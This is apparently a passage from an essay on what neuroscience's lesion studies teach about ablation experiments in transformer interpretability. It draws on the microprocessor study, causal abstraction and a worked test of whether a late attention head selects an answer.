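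These links are correlations, and Nave and colleagues describe their approach as exploratory. The patients were awake for part of the operation, and surgeons stopped removing tissue where electrical stimulation disrupted movement, language or other abilities. The data therefore contain little damage to the regions that seemed most critical during surgery.

### When a lesion is evidence of necessity

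The biologist Paul Grobstein concluded from work by Lashley and others that lesions can show what is sufficient for a behaviour but never what is necessary. If an animal still performs the behaviour after a lesion, the remaining circuits must be adequate for it. If the animal fails, they may still be adequate, because the lesion may have disturbed them from a distance. The Sprague effect supports his view, since the circuits that restore vision after the second lesion must have been present after the first.

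Seghier and Price accept the argument when a lesion's effect changes over time, differs between people or depends on context. Otherwise, they think researchers can still infer necessity if the deficit appears in everyone with the damage and persists after distant effects have had time to subside. Small lesions of the brainstem, or of the tract that carries movement commands to the spinal cord, can meet this standard. In most other places, lasting deficits tend to follow large lesions, which makes it hard to tell which part of the damage matters.

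In practice, patients rarely agree so perfectly, so Seghier and Price recommend a weaker claim, that damage to a site raises the probability of the symptom:

p(symptom | lesion) > p(symptom | no lesion)

This inequality alone does not establish a cause. In the example of A and B, damage to B also raises the probability of the deficit from 0% to 91%, because 100 of the 110 patients with damage to B have it. To rule B out, we have to look at the ten patients with damage only to B, none of whom has the deficit.

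Whether a region is necessary for a behaviour can also depend on how long after the lesion researchers test it. Nif is necessary for normal song in the first hours after its loss but not a few days later. A claim that a region is necessary should therefore specify when the researchers tested the behaviour and whether the subjects had practised since the lesion.

Even when a region is known to be necessary for an ability, the operation it performs remains unknown. Genon and colleagues distinguish behavioural functions, such as remembering events, from the operation a region performs on its inputs. Researchers have linked the hippocampus to forming memories, detecting novelty, separating similar patterns, navigating and imagining scenes. These abilities might all depend on one operation, or on several circuits that happen to lie close together. In either case, H.M.'s surgery would have impaired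 all of these abilities.

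## Which lessons from lesion studies apply to transformers

Nobody can check whether lesion studies describe the hippocampus correctly, because nobody knows exactly which operation it performs. Researchers can check such methods on a computer chip, because engineers designed its operations. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early home computers and video games. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours.

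They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which kept it permanently on. Then they checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| Stops no game | 1,565 |
| Stops one game | 186 |
| Stops two games | 200 |
| Stops all three games | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

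Transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and none is specific to a game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, by the usual logic of lesion studies, that a transistor whose lesion stops only Donkey Kong is a Donkey Kong transistor. They do not trace why particular lesions stopped only one game, but a carry error could have this effect. Suppose a transistor carries a 1 from one column of a binary sum to the next. If it is stuck on, it carries a 1 every time, which ruins sums that need no carry there and leaves the others unchanged. If only Donkey Kong computes a sum of the first kind while it starts up, only Donkey Kong fails. The transistor seems specific to Donkey Kong only because of the three programs tested, and a fourth game might also need it to carry a digit.

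The 1,565 harmless lesions are equally hard to interpret. The lesion turns a transistor on, so it cannot reveal whether every game needs that transistor to be on. The result depends on the inserted value, as it does in ablations of language models. The 1,560 transistors whose lesions stop every game resemble the components of Llama-3.2-3B that appeared in the circuits of all six tasks tested. In both cases, knowing that a part matters for every game or task tested tells us little about what it does.

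### Objections to the chip analogy

The study divided neuroscientists. When Jonas presented it at a workshop, some told him they had long had the same idea, while others said he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A brain can respond differently to the same situation, has circuits that take over when others fail, and changes its connections whenever it learns. Evolution has also made it highly specialised. Most importantly, a chip's software is separate from its hardware, while Sejnowski argues that the two are the same thing in the brain.

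The best objection to the Donkey Kong example is that engineers build a processor to run any program, so it would be surprising if a transistor served only one game. A brain region, by contrast, could be specialised for recognising faces. Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing, raised a different objection in Communications of the ACM. He agreed that inspecting a circuit's components rarely reveals its function, but argued that one group's failure with a chip does not show that a whole field will fail with the brain after decades of developing specialised tools and theories.

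Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the chip is closer in scale and specialisation to a roundworm than to a mouse. They reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has one type of transistor and no randomness, and experimenters can reach every part. This answers the objections about variability and plasticity but not the one about specialisation, because lesions are more informative when each part serves fewer purposes.

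Transformers fall between the two. Training shapes their weights for the tasks they perform, and they have no separate program. But the prompt can partly act as one, as in the looped models that used the same layers to apply whichever relation came next. A mover head can copy a name in one text and a colour in another. Someone who tested it only on names would conclude that it was specific to names, much as the chip seemed to have a transistor specific to Donkey Kong.

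Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that artificial networks are a better test of neuroscience's methods than a microprocessor, because their units add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, and the networks learn their tasks. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because experimenters who already know the answer may find it whatever method they use. But it also means there is no known answer to check a proposed explanation against, so experimenters have to derive new predictions from the explanation and test those.

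### Single lesions in a small network

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) ran a test of this kind on a small network that plays Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had produced its connections and weights. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human player. They removed its neurons and connections one at a time and then in many combinations, leaving the remaining weights unchanged.

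Removing neuron 0 with all eleven of its connections hardly affected the score, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. Neuron 0 was the most important neuron in the network according to Shapley values estimated from 1,000 random orders of removal. Single lesions also suggested that neurons 4 and −5 hindered the network, but the Shapley values attributed this effect to neuron −4.

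Fakhar and Hilgetag found that the most critical contributions came from connections through which two neurons inhibit themselves and each other. If these connections normally restrain neuron 0, cutting them leaves it too active, whereas removing the whole neuron also removes its excess activity.

A transformer has no loops within one run, but a second intervention can still repair the damage from the first, as in the Sprague effect. In the invented model that completes "The capital of France is", removing the head in layer 22 changes the answer from "Paris" to "France", because nothing then cancels the copy from layer 14. If the experimenter also blocks the layer 14 head's direct contribution to the logits, but still lets the MLP of layer 17 read that head's output, the answer is "Paris" again.

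### What is easier in a transformer

The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of studying an artificial network. Researchers can record every neuron's response to any number of inputs, read every weight, and set any neuron to any value. They and anyone else can also return to the same neurons years later, whereas a neuroscientist soon loses access to a particular neuron because the animal dies or the probe has to come out.

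Ablation therefore avoids several difficulties of lesion studies. It damages only the component that the experimenter chose, whereas a stroke can damage several regions that share an artery and so shift the apparent location of a function. Ablation is also reversible, so experimenters can run the same prompt through the intact and the damaged model instead of comparing people who may differ in other ways. Lindsay adds that neuroscientists often attribute an unexplained result to an unrecorded region or a change in the animal's state, and that they could not use these excuses with an artificial network because they would have full access to it.

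Experimenters can also combine lesions freely, but there are too many combinations to try them all. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 sets of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of any size. Experimenters therefore need a hypothesis about which heads to remove together, or a way of sampling the sets.

Having the same model available to everyone also has a drawback. A thousand experiments on GPT-2 small all study one individual, and heads can differ considerably between training runs.

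Transformer layers run in a fixed order, which limits where an ablation can have effects. Ablating a head in layer 10 leaves layers 1 to 9 unchanged, so any disturbance must be in layer 10 or later. In the brain, most regions send signals back to the regions that feed them, so the effects of a lesion can spread upstream as well as downstream.

Brains and transformers also compensate for damage on different timescales. Finches that lost the area Nif recovered their song within days. A transformer's weights do not change after an ablation, so the damaged model responds to a given prompt in the same way every time. Later components compensate within a single run, if they compensate at all. Neurologists recommend waiting for temporary effects to subside before calling a region necessary, but waiting would achieve nothing with a transformer. The closest equivalent is to hold the later components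 at their normal outputs, as in the experiments on self-repair. The damaged model can relearn only if someone trains it further. The effects of an ablation can still change over a long answer, because the model's earlier words become part of its input and it can correct a mistake in them or build on it.

### What remains difficult

Precise lesions do not help much if the function has no precise location. Millière and Buckner point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that networks often spread a concept over many neurons, each of which helps represent several concepts. Disabling one neuron therefore disturbs many functions slightly. In early experiments that disabled units at random, performance declined gradually, as rats' performance did when Lashley removed more and more of their cortex. Redundancy and degeneracy also remain problems, because transformers can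 have backup components.

Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) borrowed the lesion method in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, and their study runs into familiar problems of interpretation. In transformers that draw a box around each object in an image and name it, they set a random 30% of the attention weights in one block to zero, and repeated this with 100 random selections. They expected lesions in deeper blocks to do more damage, on the common view that features become more refined, and so more important, with depth.

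In DETR, the original model of this type, depth was an unreliable guide. Hütten and colleagues damaged the attention through which the second half of the model reads the image. The boxes became less accurate the deeper the damaged block was, up to the fifth, but damage to the sixth and last block did less harm. Damage to any of the blocks slightly improved the naming of objects. This single dissociation could mean that this attention serves only to place the boxes, or that a box's exact position is easier to disturb than an object's name. The researchers had predicted that box accuracy would fall more, because of how the two scores work.

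### An ablation as a three-variable model

In a transformer, as much as in a brain, showing that a part is relevant to a behavior does not show what role it plays. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes this difference between relevance and role mathematically, by specifying when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a complicated network. Each variable in the simple model must correspond to some part of the network, and changing the variable must have the same effect as changing that part.

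For an ablation, the simple model needs only three variables. These are the input x, the output y and a switch z, which is 1 if the experimenter has ablated the component and 0 otherwise. Let N(x) be the intact network's output and D(x) the degraded output on the task that the component supposedly serves. Then

y = D(x) if z = 1 and x belongs to that task

y = N(x) in all other cases

The second line requires the ablation to leave other tasks unaffected, so the equations describe a single dissociation. The switch records whether someone has disturbed the component. The equations have no variable for what the component carries, such as the name of a country, or for what later parts do with it. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation studies test whether a model uses a concept but do not characterise how the model uses it.

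The chip shows that even the first half of this conclusion needs care. Suppose that disabling a certain transistor stops only Donkey Kong. Let x be one of the three games, and let D(x) be a failure to draw the first frame. The equations of the three-variable model then hold exactly for all six combinations of game and switch setting, even though no part of the chip represents Donkey Kong. The mistake is in the name given to the switch, which the equations do not test.

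The strength of the evidence from an ablation depends on which hypotheses are being compared. For the head in layer 22 of the invented model, a broken answer is strong evidence against the hypothesis that the head does nothing. But "it selects the capital" and "it suppresses the country" both predict a broken answer, so observing one leaves their relative odds unchanged. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot distinguish. They compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

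Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole circuits. If removing a circuit changes the behaviour, that supports a claim about that ablation on the tested prompts, but does not show that the behaviour is located only in that circuit. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also notes that ablation measures how important components are, not how they affect one another.

A more detailed model replaces the switch with a variable that has several possible values. Suppose the hypothesis is that a component carries the name of a country, and the experimenter has ten prompts, each asking for the capital of a different country. Inserting the component's activation from each prompt into each of the others gives 10 × 9 = 90 tests, and the hypothesis predicts a particular capital in every one. Geiger and colleagues call such replacements interchange interventions, and the share of correct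 predictions measures how faithful the simple model is. Correct predictions in most of the tests are much better evidence than 90 broken answers would be, because the vaguer hypothesis that the component matters somehow doesn't predict any of the 90 capitals. As with any patch, though, an earlier layer could have worked out the country.

### Principles for inferring a mechanism

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives principles from the history of both fields. Two of them matter most for claims about location.

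One lesson is to distinguish information that a system merely represents from information it uses. In human vision, for example, a decoder can recover an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but activity in only some of them predicts how people categorise the object. Jonas and Kording found a more extreme case in the microprocessor they studied, where the activity of several transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of them was directly involved in setting it. Millière and Buckner make the same point with a pond. If someone throws in block letters that spell a word, a sufficiently good instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use it. Hu and colleagues recommend testing whether a network uses some information by removing or changing it and checking whether later computations change as expected.

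The other principle is to distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Researchers should first state which operation they think a component performs, then predict where and when an intervention will have an effect, which later quantities will change and how, and which will stay roughly the same. This is difficult because the true operation may be one that nobody has considered. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* gives the example of a neuron that responds to dog heads, which might detect the whole head, an ear, the fur, or something unrelated that tends to appear in the same pictures.

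Results also depend on the measurement, so the choice of ablation or decoder is part of the evidence. The choice of a unit of explanation, such as a single head, is itself a hypothesis. Once researchers have assigned roles to several components, they have to test how those components depend on one another. Finally, they should check what stays the same when the prompts, the task or the training run change.

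### Testing "this late head selects the answer"

Suppose a 24-layer model reads "The box is red, the cup is blue and the hat is green. The colour of the cup is" and answers "blue". A head in layer 22 attends from the last position to "blue" and raises its logit, and ablating the head often makes the model answer wrongly. A common inference from this kind of evidence is that the head selects the answer.

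Here, a head selects if it receives the options and the question as separate inputs and picks the option that fits the question. A head that copies an option already chosen by earlier layers does not select. The table shows how the principles apply to the claim.

| What to establish | Experiment | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The effect does not depend on the method | Ablate the head with several replacement values and compare the logit of "blue" with those of "red" and "green" | The effect appears with only one kind of replacement |
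| A single head is the right unit | Run the remaining tests on this head and on groups that include it | Only a group passes |
| The model uses the head's output | Insert the head's output from the same text with a question about the hat, and hold later components at their normal outputs | "Green" gains nothing relative to "blue" |
| The head does the choosing | Change only what the head reads at the last position, as described below | The head follows a choice made earlier |
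| The head depends on the right inputs | Remove from its input the information about which colour belongs to which object | It still picks "blue" reliably |
| The role is general | Change the objects, the order and the kind of option, and repeat the tests in other training runs | The head picks correctly only for colours, or only in certain positions |

The test of who does the choosing needs a second text, such as "The hat is yellow, the box is black and the cup is white. The colour of the hat is". The experimenter runs the model on it and saves the residual stream at the last position, just before layer 22. The model then processes the first text again, but at the last position this one head reads the saved vector. Every other component reads its usual input. The saved vector could tell the head three different things, and each leads it to favour a different colour:

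- If the head uses the question, it looks for the hat in the first text and favours "green".
- If it uses a pointer to the option that earlier layers chose, it goes to the first option and favours "red".
- If it uses an answer that earlier layers have already written at the last position, it favours "yellow", a word that does not occur in the first text.

Only "green" supports the claim. The saved vector may well contain all three kinds of information, and a probe might recover each, so probing could not show which one the head uses. Ablation could not show this either, because removing the head would remove its support for "blue" in all three cases.

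The experimenter should measure what the head adds to each logit as well as the final answer. Other heads still receive the original question, and their contributions may outweigh this one's, so an unchanged answer would not refute the claim. A head could also fail the test and still be indispensable. In GPT-2 small, for example, much of the selection, as defined here, happens before the name movers run.

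Because the head is late in the model, only the MLP of layer 22 and the two layers after it can respond to an intervention on the head's output. The experimenter therefore has few components to hold fixed. But any of the 21 layers before the head could already have determined the answer, which makes the rival explanations more plausible than they would be for a head in layer 3.

A negative result in the last row of the table means the claim should be narrowed, but not necessarily abandoned. If the head picks correctly among colours but not among cities, it may select only colours. If no head in a second training run passes the same tests, the claim holds only for the first model. If a head in layer 17 of the second model passes them, the same role appears in a different layer. Hu and colleagues expect researchers to go back and forth between the steps in this way, and to change the unit of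 explanation if the stable pattern is in a group of heads or in the algorithm they carry out together.
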